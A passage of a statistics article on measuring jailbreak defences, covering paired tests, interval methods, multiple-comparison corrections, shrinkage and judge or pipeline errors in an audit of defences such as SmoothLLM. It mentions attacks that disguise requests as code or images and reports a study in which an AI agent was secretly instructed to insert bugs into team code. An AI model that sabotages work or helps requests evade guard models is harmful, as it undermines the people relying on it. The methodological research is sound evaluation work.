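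Some rows are more plausible than others. If a prompt's success in one arm had no bearing on its success in the other, about 44 prompts would flip. Pairing would then gain nothing, and the exact p of 0.049 is close to the 0.047 from the unpaired test with the usual correction for small counts. The published p ≈ 0.03 leaves out that correction. More than 44 flips would mean that prompts that worked without SmoothLLM were less likely than the others to work with it. This could happen if random typos make some jailbreaks fail and others work, but it would be unusual.

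Other paired jailbreak results also have fewer flips than unrelated verdicts would produce. Zhang, Guan and colleagues used the exact McNemar test to compare two versions of the same 100 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ASR fell from 52% to 28% (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶), and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 42% to 17% (p = 1 × 10⁻⁵). These p-values imply 28 and 33 flips, whereas unrelated verdicts would have given about 51 and 45. The Gemini change would be more significant in an unpaired test (p ≈ 0.0001 against 0.0005), but the Claude change is more significant in the paired test because fewer of Claude's verdicts flipped.

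*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a defence of the same type as SmoothLLM on Vicuna 7B, an older open model. The attack, a search that wraps a harmful request in fluent framing sentences, was run three times on each of 100 requests. The defence lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 74% to 65%. In 43 of the 300 pairs of attempts, the attack succeeded only without the defence, and in 15 it succeeded only with it. The verdict therefore flipped in 58 pairs, compared with about 128 expected if the verdicts with and without the defence were unrelated. The search wrote new prompts for each arm, so the attempts in a pair share the same harmful request but not the same exact text.

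In these three comparisons, the number of flips was between 45% and 74% of the number expected if the verdicts were unrelated. If the same holds for Phi-4, between 20 and 32 prompts flipped, and p is between about 0.003 and 0.02. This is only a guess from a few other experiments, but it suggests that the paired evidence for this comparison is somewhat stronger than the published test indicates.

Pratap and colleagues state that all 13,800 of their evaluation records are public. If the records show which prompt each verdict belongs to, anyone can match Phi-4's 100 undefended verdicts to its 100 verdicts under SmoothLLM and fill in the table. Otherwise, the comparison needs a new run. The Self-Denoised Smoothing arm would be harder to match, since 43 of its 600 conversations ended in errors and a prompt with a missing verdict can't form a pair.

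Even a small paired p-value wouldn't rule out a measurement fault.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

For a single ASR, the Wilson interval works well even in small samples. With p for the observed ASR, n for the number of prompts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

```
            p + z²/(2n)  ±  z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) )
interval =  --------------------------------------------
                            1 + z²/n
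```

The more familiar interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. It gives absurd results when p is near 0 or 1. If a model refuses all 100 attacks, the interval for the attack success rate runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the model always refuses. The Wilson interval for the same result is 0 to 3.7%.

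*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Wilson intervals came close to the intended coverage. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval is also safe, but usually wider than necessary.

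Phi-4's Wilson intervals overlap, at 16.7% to 33.2% without SmoothLLM and 29.1% to 47.8% with it, but an unpaired test on the same data gives p ≈ 0.03. Overlap therefore doesn't rule out a significant difference, though people often read it that way. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the rates differ by about 3.9 times the standard error of a single rate, while an unpaired test reaches p = 0.05 at about 2.8 times. Separate intervals also ignore the pairing, and accounting for it usually makes the estimate of the difference more precise.

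In another example, from *EvoSafeHarness*, successful attacks on GLM-5 in finance tasks fell from 15 to 7 out of 70, with Wilson intervals of 13.4% to 32.4% and 4.9% to 19.2%. The intervals overlap, and an unpaired chi-squared test gives p ≈ 0.06. But the harness blocked ten attacks that had previously succeeded and let through only two that had previously failed, so the paired test gives p = 0.039.

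The difference between two rates is usually real if their separate intervals don't overlap. If the intervals do overlap, telling whether the rates differ still requires a test or an interval for the difference itself.

### Several answers per prompt

Repeated answers to the same prompt can't be counted as separate prompts. Suppose a defence makes 5 of 100 prompts go from never working to always working, and has no effect on the other 95. With ten answers per prompt in each arm, pairing every answer would give 50 flips to harmful and none to safe, for p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Analysing by prompt would give five flips and p = 0.06.

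The tiny p-value applies only to these 100 prompts. Only five prompts provide evidence about this kind of attack in general, which is why Miller advises against pooling all the answers.

The usual solution is to average within each prompt first. A prompt that gets three harmful answers out of ten without the defence and five out of ten with it has a difference of 0.2. A permutation test then works as follows:

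1. Work out the average difference over all the prompts.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin to decide whether to swap its two averages, and work out the overall average difference again.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the average difference is at least as far from zero as the real one.

A permutation test within prompts randomly swaps the verdicts with and without the defence on each prompt. With one answer per prompt, this is equivalent to McNemar's test, because swapping two equal verdicts changes nothing and only prompts with different verdicts affect the result. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use images, averages three answers per prompt and applies this kind of test to the averages.

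A bootstrap gives an interval for the difference. It draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and uses each drawn prompt's averages from both arms to calculate the average difference. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of these average differences forms the interval. Drawing individual answers instead of whole prompts would repeat the pooling mistake. For the same reason, if several prompts come from the same template, the bootstrap should draw whole template families. This could matter for the audit, because one of its sources is a family of jailbreak templates.

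Alotaibi and Ahmed's result shows how much the unit of analysis can matter. Their exact McNemar test gives p = 0.0003 for 43 flips against 15, but it treats the three attempts on each request as separate pairs. They estimate that the choice of request accounts for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds. If the three attempts had always flipped together, the evidence would amount to about 14 requests against 5, with p at about 0.06. The correct p-value is probably between these two, because repeated attacks on the same request agreed only partly. Averaging the three attempts on each request before testing would give the correct value directly.

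Using pairing and averaging together can make a comparison much more sensitive. Wang gives figures for models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval test. An unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a difference of 11 points for p to fall below 0.05. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4 points for typical pairs of models.

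### Very small counts

The bootstrap and the paired standard error both fail when few prompts flip. If none flip, both give an interval of exactly zero, as if the test had ruled out even the smallest effect. In simulations of paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues found every non-Bayesian interval they tried unreliable in small samples.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals instead. These start from a prior, which describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and update it with the results. For a paired comparison, a simple prior treats all combinations of the shares of prompts that flip to harmful, flip to safe or don't flip as equally likely. With this prior, if none of 100 prompts flips, the 95% interval for the change in ASR is −2.9 to +2.9 points. Bowyer and colleagues use the same type of prior for a different table of counts, and a more elaborate model for paired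 comparisons.

Bayesian methods can also give the probability that the defended arm is worse. Suppose there are 2 failures out of 100 without a defence and 5 out of 100 with one. The simplest version, which treats the arms as independent and every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, gives an 86% probability that the true failure rate is higher with the defence.

The 86% probability is not much stronger evidence than the p ≈ 0.44 from Fisher's exact test, because both come from the same seven failures. The calculation also assumes that, before the test, the defence was as likely to raise the failure rate as to lower it. Someone with good reason to think that this type of defence usually helps should use a prior that reflects it, which would give a probability below 86%.

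## Reading the worst result in a large table

Phi-4's 14-point rise under SmoothLLM stands out because it is the largest increase in a table of 30 comparisons. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in one in 20 comparisons where nothing has changed, so 30 such tests produce 1.5 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. About half of false alarms would look like improvements, so the chance of at least one false regression is 53%.

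Small rises that don't reach significance are even more common. If no defence had any effect, any change would be equally likely to be a rise or a fall, so about half of the changes would look like regressions.

The audit's five comparisons for each model aren't independent, because they all use the same undefended run. If that run has unusually few failures, every defence on that model looks worse. Suppose Phi-4's true undefended ASR were 30% instead of the measured 24%. Its rises under SmoothLLM, Self-Denoised Smoothing and Semantic Smoothing would then shrink from 14, 12 and 8 points to 8, 6 and 2. Sharing a baseline makes false alarms cluster, though it doesn't change their average number.

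### The floor effect

A model that starts with an ASR of zero can only stay there or get worse. Pratap and colleagues discuss the increases on the four resistant models and the two vulnerable ones separately, but they don't give a count for each group. A recount of their cells gives this:

| Undefended ASR | Cells | Rose | Fell | No change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (four models) | 20 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
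| 24% or 56% (Phi-4 and Granite) | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 30 | 11 | 6 | 13 |

A sign test treats each rise or fall as a coin toss, so it isn't valid for the 20 cells where a fall was impossible. The seven rises and no falls in those cells would give p = 0.016, but this isn't good evidence of harm. In the other ten cells, four rises and six falls give p = 0.75. The total of 11 rises is therefore very weak evidence about whether these defences tend to do harm.

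The seven rises could all come from very rare failures that the defences did not cause. Suppose each of the four resistant models gives a harmful answer to 0.4% of these prompts, with or without a defence. About a third of 100-prompt runs would then contain at least one harmful answer, so we would expect to see one in six or seven of the 20 defended cells. The chance that all four undefended runs contained none would be about one in five.

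The sizes of the rises are harder to explain this way. If the true ASR were 0.4%, fewer than one run in 1,000 would produce four or more harmful answers, but the audit has four such cells. If the true ASR were 3% for Gemma and DeepSeek-R1, rises of four or five points would be ordinary, and about one undefended run in 20 would still produce no harmful answers. But a 3% rate wouldn't explain DeepSeek-R1's rise to 11%.

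More prompts help tell these cases apart, but only up to a point. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of trials, some harm rates are so low that a run with no harmful answers can't be informative evidence of safety.

### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of one or more false alarms in a whole set of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among the results it flags. For m tests at the 5% level:

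```
Bonferroni:           flag every p ≤ 0.05 / m

Holm:                 sort the p-values from smallest to largest
                      flag the i-th if p ≤ 0.05 / (m − i + 1)
                      stop at the first failure

Benjamini-Hochberg:   find the largest i for which the
                      i-th smallest p ≤ 0.05 × i / m
                      flag that result and all the smaller ones
```

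Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer results. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), one of seven candidate rules failed Bonferroni but passed Holm, because the other six had already passed and Holm loosens the threshold after each pass. The difference is often small. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) planted known effects in audit data and found that Holm flagged almost the same cells as Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much larger share of its flags were false.

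Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, showed that the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate when no effect is real and is lower otherwise. Their method is therefore more lenient when a table contains many real effects. Their proof assumed independent tests, so its guarantee is less exact for the audit, where the tests share undefended runs. The Bonferroni and Holm guarantees hold however the tests are related.

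The table below shows the three corrections applied to the four smallest p-values in the audit. These p-values were calculated from the published percentages, with 100 prompts per arm. The p-value for DeepSeek-R1 comes from Fisher's exact test, and the other three come from the chi-squared test that Pratap and colleagues used.

| Cell | Change in ASR | p | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
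| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite, Self-Denoised Smoothing | −28 | 0.00006 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Erase-and-Check | +11 | 0.0007 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0033 |
| Phi-4, perplexity filter | −13 | 0.016 | 0.0017 | 0.0018 | 0.0050 |
| Phi-4, SmoothLLM | +14 | 0.03 | 0.0017 | 0.0019 | 0.0067 |

The first two cells remain significant under all three methods, and neither of Phi-4's does under any of them. DeepSeek-R1's rise is the only regression that remains significant. But a correction accounts only for chance, so a measurement fault is still the more likely explanation for the rise.

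A paired test could change the conclusion about Phi-4 with SmoothLLM. The rise would be significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction if 18 or fewer prompts flipped, and after the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg correction if 22 or fewer did. Comparable jailbreak results suggested between 20 and 32 flips, so the rise is probably not significant under Bonferroni or Holm but might be under Benjamini-Hochberg.

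### Which tests belong in the count

The threshold depends on how many tests are in the family. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, ranks nine models and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours. It corrects for all 36 pairs because the ranking depends on all of them. Three of the eight gaps are not significant after this correction.

Correcting for a narrower family of tests is fair if the researchers chose the family beforehand. Zhang, Guan and colleagues fixed four families in advance, each for one question, and applied the Holm correction within each. One family had 24 tests of whether a guardrail helped, and 12 of them remained significant after correction.

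Pratap and colleagues could make a similar argument, since they predicted before looking at the data that SmoothLLM's ASR would be at or above the baseline. SmoothLLM's six cells would then form their own family, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083. Phi-4's p-value of 0.03 is also above this threshold.

Many jailbreak evaluations do not correct for multiple comparisons. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found significant differences between 14 of 21 pairs of models and left the p-values uncorrected because the evaluation was exploratory. Chance would explain about one of the 14, so the overall finding that the models differ is reliable, but the result for any single pair is less reliable.

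Correcting for multiple comparisons can remove a false positive. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 16 cells for signs of unstated reasoning. Seven were significant before Holm correction and six after. The one that lost significance was a negative control, a case included because it should show no effect.

### Why the largest regression usually shrinks on a rerun

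The largest measured change in a table is usually the largest partly because noise pushed it in the same direction as the true effect. In a rerun, the noise is equally likely to push either way, so the measured change tends to be smaller. Statisticians call the initial overstatement the winner's curse and the later shrinkage regression to the mean.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when someone picks the largest of K measured effects:

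```
average overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. κ is the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.04 for 30. If ten defences have no effect and the noise has a standard deviation of five points, the largest measured rise will still average 7.7 points.

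Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the same effect on capability leaderboards. They split each of 14 benchmarks in half at random, picked the top model on one half and scored it again on the other. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the winner's two scores differed by an average of 2.4 points, mostly because luck had inflated its score on the half used to pick it. Bad luck likewise tends to make scores near the bottom of a leaderboard too low. The largest correction they estimated for a full benchmark was 3.9 points, on a test with 50 tasks and 81 models.

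The rerun has to include the undefended arm. If Phi-4's 24% baseline was a lucky result, comparing a new SmoothLLM run with it would leave the same sampling error in the difference.

A result far above the average can also be real. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran 36 versions of one attack on Mistral 7B. The best version had an ASR of 81%, and the average was 16%. Much of that gap must be real, because a version that differed from the best one only in having two worked examples instead of one scored 80%. The 81% is a poor guide to how the attack usually performs, but a rerun of the best version would probably give a similar number.

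### Multilevel models

A multilevel model estimates all the cells in a table together. It assumes that their true effects are spread around a common average, estimates how wide the spread is, and pulls each measured effect toward the average. In its simplest form:

```
adjusted effect = average + w × (measured effect − average)

w = (true spread)² / ( (true spread)² + (standard error)² )
```

A noisy result has a small w and moves a lot, while a precise one hardly moves. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) calls this partial pooling, because it lies between treating all the results as one and treating each as unrelated to the rest.

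Across the ten Phi-4 and Granite cells, the average change is −2.9 points and the standard deviation is 13.2. If each change has a standard error of 5 points, w is 0.86 and Phi-4's rise under SmoothLLM shrinks from 14 points to about 12. If pairing doesn't reduce the standard error, it is 6.5 points and the rise shrinks to about 10. These estimates are only a rough guide to what a rerun would find, because ten cells give a poor estimate of the spread, Granite's 28-point fall accounts for much of that spread, and the calculation ignores the shared undefended runs. The 20 cells with a zero baseline need a version of the model built for yes-or-no outcomes, since a bell curve fits them badly.

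Clinical researchers use the same approach for subgroups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) explains that readers tend to overinterpret extreme subgroup results, and cites simulations in which shrinkage substantially reduced the average squared error. In AI safety, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used partial pooling across the five laboratory tasks in a trial that tested whether language models help beginners.

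Shrinkage improves accuracy on average, but it can make an individual estimate less accurate. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows that this is most likely when the original estimate was already precise or when the true effect is far from the average. If a defence badly weakens one model and does not affect the others, the true effect on that model is far from the average, so a multilevel model would understate the harm.

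### What strict correction misses

A Bonferroni correction over 40 tests requires about 2.1 times as many questions as a single uncorrected test to detect the same difference, according to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026). The same calculation gives 2.0 for 30 tests. Most people don't double their prompt set to compensate, so they detect fewer real differences.

The next table gives the chance of flagging a real regression when the change in ASR has a standard error of 5 points, which is plausible for Phi-4. The last row gives the average number of false regressions in 30 tests if no defence has any effect.

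| True rise in ASR | Flag at p < 0.20 | Flag at p < 0.05 | Flag at p < 0.0017 (Bonferroni) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 39% | 17% | 2% |
| 10 points | 76% | 52% | 13% |
| 15 points | 96% | 85% | 44% |
| False regressions in 30 tests | 3 | 0.75 | 0.025 |

Bonferroni would miss a real 15-point regression more than half the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also reports low detection rates in simulations. With yes-or-no scores, Bonferroni detected the best arm's true effect only 21% of the time, while its family-wise error rate was 2.3%, less than half of what it allows.

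A strict threshold also worsens the exaggeration. With a standard error of 5 points, a measured rise must reach 9.8 points to pass p < 0.05 and 15.7 points to pass the Bonferroni threshold. If the true rise is 5 points, any estimate that passes the Bonferroni threshold is more than three times the true value.

*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* reports a result that may be real even though it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One AI agent in a programming team had secret instructions to insert bugs, which usually lowered the share of problems the team solved. With one small model, Gemma 3 4B, the share rose from 30% to 40%. The team solved 32 problems that it had failed without sabotage, and failed 16 that it had solved (p = 0.021 before correction).

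The study applied the Holm correction to ten tests. Six had smaller p-values than this one, so its threshold was 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and the result was not significant. It would have been significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, where the threshold was 0.035. The result also depends on which tests are corrected together. The study's table for this style of prompt lists 20 tests, and including them all would lower the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold to 0.0175, making the result non-significant again.

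The reversal could be real even though it failed the correction, and there is a plausible reason for it. Small models often lost track of the task when given long role descriptions, and the sabotage instructions may have brought this one back to writing code. The effect went in the same direction when the study added a checking and repair stage (23 problems gained, 12 lost, p = 0.063), but this is weak confirmation because both set-ups tested the same model on the same problems.

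The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. For a safety team deciding whether to deploy a defence, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary rerun, while a missed regression can reach users. The team could reasonably rerun every regression with p < 0.20 and save the strict threshold for a public claim that a defence does harm. In the audit, the team would rerun at least six of the 11 increases, including Phi-4's under SmoothLLM and DeepSeek-R1's under Erase-and-Check.

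## Measurement faults that look like side effects

Rerunning an evaluation can help show whether a regression was due to chance, but not whether it came from a measurement fault that affects only one arm. If a judge misclassifies the defended model's answers, or a coding error changes its prompts, the same fault will recur in every rerun, and the extra data will make the false regression look more certain.

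### Judge errors that depend on the arm

A judge misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful. Together these determine the ASR it reports:

```
observed ASR =   sensitivity × true ASR
               + false-positive rate × (1 − true ASR)
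```

Suppose the true ASR is 5% and the judge's sensitivity is 95% in both arms, but its false-positive rate is 2% on undefended answers and 6% on defended ones.

```
undefended:   0.95 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.0665
defended:     0.95 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.95 = 0.1045
```

The ASR appears to rise by 3.8 points, although both arms are equally safe. An unpaired test gives p ≈ 0.34 with 100 prompts per arm, and most people would attribute the difference to chance, but the same test gives p ≈ 0.002 with 1,000 prompts per arm.

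At a low ASR, false positives matter much more than misses because nearly all answers are harmless. If sensitivity fell from 95% to 91% instead, with the false-positive rate still at 2%, the observed ASR would change by only 0.2 points. A judge with the same error rates in both arms only shrinks a real difference, by about 7% at 95% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate.

A defence can change a judge's false-positive rate by changing how the model fails to help. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on answers that fail as jailbreaks but might fool a judge. The table gives the percentage of these answers that each judge counted as a success.

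| Type of failed answer | HarmBench judge | StrongREJECT judge | PAIR judge | Refusal-word search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees at first, then refuses | 31 | 22 | 17 | 8 |
| Declines, then gives general advice | 13 | 25 | 10 | 36 |
| Restates the request without answering | 64 | 17 | 17 | 88 |
| Garbled text | 36 | 11 | 15 | 74 |
| Answers a different question | 22 | 39 | 12 | 73 |

The true error rates are probably a little lower, because a few of these answers did contain something harmful, but the differences between rows are large. If a defence turned six of 100 plain refusals into empty restatements of the request, the HarmBench judge would count about four of those six as successful attacks. Defences that paraphrase or scramble the prompt could easily have this effect.

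In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested guard models that screen requests to AI systems handling both text and images. The attacks disguised each request as code, logic or a picture of text. The model often only repeated or transcribed the disguised request, which a judge following HarmBench's standard instructions could count as harm, so they added a rule that repeating a request does not count as a successful attack. They also found that HarmBench's own classifier has a length limit, which 15 of 100 hand-labelled answers exceeded. A defence that makes answers longer or shorter would change how many a judge with such a limit can process.

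Judges can also miss harm because of the wording around it. Huang and colleagues found that safety disclaimers and educational framing led model judges to pass harmful answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured this effect using 596 answers that people had already labelled. Gao put a refusal sentence in front of the answers that each judge had correctly called harmful, leaving the answers themselves unchanged. The last column gives the share of verdicts that this reversed.

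| Judge | Harmful verdicts that were right | Sensitivity | Reversed by a refusal sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 87.5% |

The last three judges are small general-purpose models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so stronger judges may do much better. The last row is based on only 16 answers. Still, with judges like these, a safety instruction that makes a model apologise before it complies would look like an improvement, and a defence that removes such apologies would look like a regression even with no change in the harmful content.

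Zhang, Wang and colleagues also scored the same stored answers with two judges, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. They counted a harmful request as broken if any of eleven attacks worked on it. With one guard in place, ASR was 78% under GPT-5 mini and 83% under GPT-5 nano. Adding a second screening step lowered it to 49% and 63% respectively, a reduction of 29 points under GPT-5 mini but 20 under GPT-5 nano. The step helps under both judges, but the nine-point difference between the two estimates is far larger than the regressions people usually argue about.

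### Correcting for the judge's errors

Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of its harmful verdicts that are right. This works for the HarmBench classifier on Gao's data, where about 45% of the answers are harmful. But precision falls when harmful answers are rare. Gao's figures imply that the classifier's false-positive rate is about 16%. At a true ASR of 5%, it would report about 20%, and only a quarter of its harmful verdicts would be right. Multiplying by 0.835, its precision on Gao's data, would give 17%, still more than three times the true rate. Using one precision for both arms also can't remove a false regression, because it scales both ASRs by the same factor.

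Rearranging the earlier formula gives a better correction:

```
              observed ASR − false-positive rate
true ASR  =  -----------------------------------
              sensitivity − false-positive rate
```

In the worked example, using each arm's own error rates gives 5% in both arms. Using the average false-positive rate of 4% for both arms gives 2.9% and 7.1%, which makes the false regression slightly larger. People therefore need to label answers from each arm separately.

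The usual validation sets are too small to measure a judge's false-positive rate precisely. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) checked a GPT-4 judge against three experts on 100 answers and reports a false-positive rate of 4.8%. The published rates imply three mistakes on 62 harmless answers, so the 95% Wilson interval is 1.7% to 13.3%. A check of this size can't distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 6%.

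Another method avoids estimating the two error rates. People label a random subsample of answers in each arm, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and the average disagreement with the judge becomes the correction:

```
corrected ASR =   judge's ASR on all answers
                + average of (human label − judge's label)
                  in the subsample
```

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Huang and colleagues cite in support of model judges, builds on this idea. The correction is also noisy. In the worked example, labelling 100 answers per arm gives the correction to the difference a standard error of 2.8 points, too large to show that the 3.8-point rise is false. Labelling 400 per arm reduces it to 1.4 points.

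It often takes less work to read just the answers that matter most. Only flips change the ASR, so someone can read both answers to every flipped prompt without knowing which arm each came from. In the worked example, the judge flags about 17 answers across 200, so a person could check them all and remove the false positives. This wouldn't find harmful answers that the judge missed, and human readers make mistakes too. When two people checked 80 of the altered answers in Gao's study, the opening refusal misled one of them twice.

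Three people checked some of the audit's labels, but Pratap and colleagues don't report how often the judge was wrong, either overall or for each defence. The judge's false-positive rate was clearly low in the undefended arm, where it flagged none of the 400 answers from the four resistant models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that Llama Guard had the lowest false-positive rate of six candidate judges. But the audit applied its own rubric with Llama-Guard-3, and neither result covers answers given under a defence.

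Judge error alone could explain Phi-4's 14-point rise under SmoothLLM only if the false-positive rate on Phi-4's harmless answers were about 18 points higher with the defence than without it. Some judges' false-positive rates do vary that much between types of failed answer, but a large share of Phi-4's refusals would have had to change type. Judge error could more easily explain part of the rise.

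### Arms that differ in more than the defence

Scoring the defended and undefended models with different judges can produce an apparent regression even if their answers are identical. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) scored the same 12 million answers from a small Qwen model with two judges. The HarmBench classifier labelled 0.3% of them unsafe, and a Granite judge labelled 4.4% unsafe. A team that switched from the first judge to the second after testing the undefended model could see a regression of about four points from the switch alone.

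A difference in prompts can also look like a side effect. The audit has 100 undefended conversations per model but 200 under Semantic Smoothing. The comparison is fair if the 200 are two answers to each of the same 100 prompts. But if half of them used other prompts, those prompts might have been harder to refuse. For example, if the defence did nothing and the extra prompts succeeded 69% of the time, Granite's ASR would still rise from 56% to the reported 62.5%.

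Failed runs can also distort a comparison. Defences that call the model many times per prompt have more chances to time out or crash, and researchers score these failures in different ways. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts technical errors as refusals, so an unreliable defence looks safer than it is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues leave failed runs out of the ASR, which can make a defence look worse if the failures mostly occur on prompts that the model would have refused. Phi-4 gave 24 harmful answers to 100 prompts without a defence. If failed runs removed seven of its refusals, its ASR would rise from 24% to 25.8% with no change in behaviour.

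The audit lost 43 of 600 runs, or 7.2%, under Self-Denoised Smoothing and calculated the ASR from the rest. Pratap and colleagues don't say which models lost runs. If Phi-4 lost seven, its ASR on all 100 prompts could be anywhere from about 33% to 41%, instead of the reported 36%. Comparing only the prompts that finished in both arms at least keeps the prompt sets the same. Counting all the missing runs first as safe and then as harmful shows how much they could change the ASR.

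A small difference in settings can have a large effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often guards block harmless requests presented as images. When they drew a new sample, they accidentally left the request in the accompanying text as well. A guard that reads only text blocked 74% of these requests, but none after they removed the text. They first had to establish that the leftover text, not the new sample, caused the gap, and they now check this setting automatically on every run.

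They also compared their code line by line with the published methods and found errors in four attacks and two defences. The errors had made the attacks weaker than the originals. They fixed the code and reran 76 conditions with 100 harmful requests each. Of the 36 comparisons that had used the faulty code, 35 showed no statistically significant change.

The corrected code revealed a regression that the errors had hidden. The preprocessor being tested restates disguised requests in plain language for the guard to check. Adding it to Llama-Guard-3 raised the ASR of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, from 66% to 78% (p = 0.017 before correction for multiple tests). The same comparison had shown no significant change before the code was corrected. Both arms had used the same faulty attacks, so a fault shared by both arms can still distort a comparison, for example by weakening the attacks that a defence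 handles badly.

Another error unfairly helped the two existing defences in the comparison. The test software gave them the harmful request in plain language, which wouldn't be available in a real disguised attack. Fixing this changed their attack success rates by between −4 and +7 points.

### Checking a block-only defence

A defence that only blocks answers can't raise the attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed set of answers, so a rise means that the model generated new answers or that something in the pipeline differs between the runs.

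Zhang, Wang and colleagues show that regenerating a model's answers can change the measured ASR, even with greedy decoding. In 15 pairs of conditions, the guard received identical text and so made the same decisions, but the model answered again each time. The ASRs differed by up to 4 points, and the verdict changed on up to 19 of 100 prompts.

Saving the model's answers and applying the guard's decisions to them afterwards removes this variation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did something similar to compare three blocking rules. Their system screens both the original request and a plain-language version of it. It can block when both look unsafe, when the plain-language version does, or when either does. Each rule blocks everything the previous one does, so the ASR can't rise from one rule to the next. With one guard, it fell from 76% to 61% to 38%. They checked all 22 sets of results for a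 rise, which would have revealed a fault in the data or the code, and found none.

This logic applies only when the comparison is with no guard. Changing an existing guard can let through attacks that the old version stopped, as the preprocessor did with Llama-Guard-3. The guard had blocked 94% of the attacks written as code, but it blocked only 21% after the preprocessor restated them in prose. The ASR was still below the unguarded model's 89%. The logic also doesn't apply to a filter that deletes part of a prompt and passes on the rest, which isn't block-only because the model then answers a different text.

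### Five increases in the audit that shouldn't be possible

Five of the audit's 11 increases occurred with the perplexity filter or Erase-and-Check. Both defences are block-only as published, but whether they were block-only in the audit depends on how Pratap and colleagues implemented them.

The paper describes the perplexity filter as "offline scoring", which suggests the filter assessed the prompts separately from the model's answers. The detector flagged none of the 3,000 records. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered out 803 records. If filtering means blocking, this could only lower the ASR, but Gemma's ASR rose from 0 to 5% and DeepSeek-R1's from 0 to 1.2%.

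With 500 records per model, the percentages correspond to 25 harmful records for Gemma, 6 for DeepSeek-R1, 55 for Phi-4 and 260 for Granite. These add up to the reported total of 346, so the column pools all five threshold settings. Three of the four counts are multiples of five, as they would be if each model answered every prompt once and the filter then scored the prompts at all five thresholds.

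On this reading, Gemma gave five harmful answers to 100 prompts here and none in the undefended run. The detector did nothing, so this arm is effectively a second undefended run with some records filtered out. Five prompts changed from safe to harmful and none changed the other way, which gives p = 0.0625, so chance could explain the increase. DeepSeek-R1's six records could come from as few as two prompts. The perplexity detector can't have caused Phi-4's fall from 24% to 11%. The token-ratio rule may have caused it, or the two runs may have differed in some other way.

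The audit tested Erase-and-Check at three depths, deleting 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and found 79 harmful answers out of 600 at each depth (an ASR of 13.16%). If the models had answered afresh at each depth and even 20 of the 600 verdicts had flipped between depths, all three totals would match only about 1% of the time. The audit probably used one set of answers for all three depths, in which case the 1,800 records contain only 600 separate answers.

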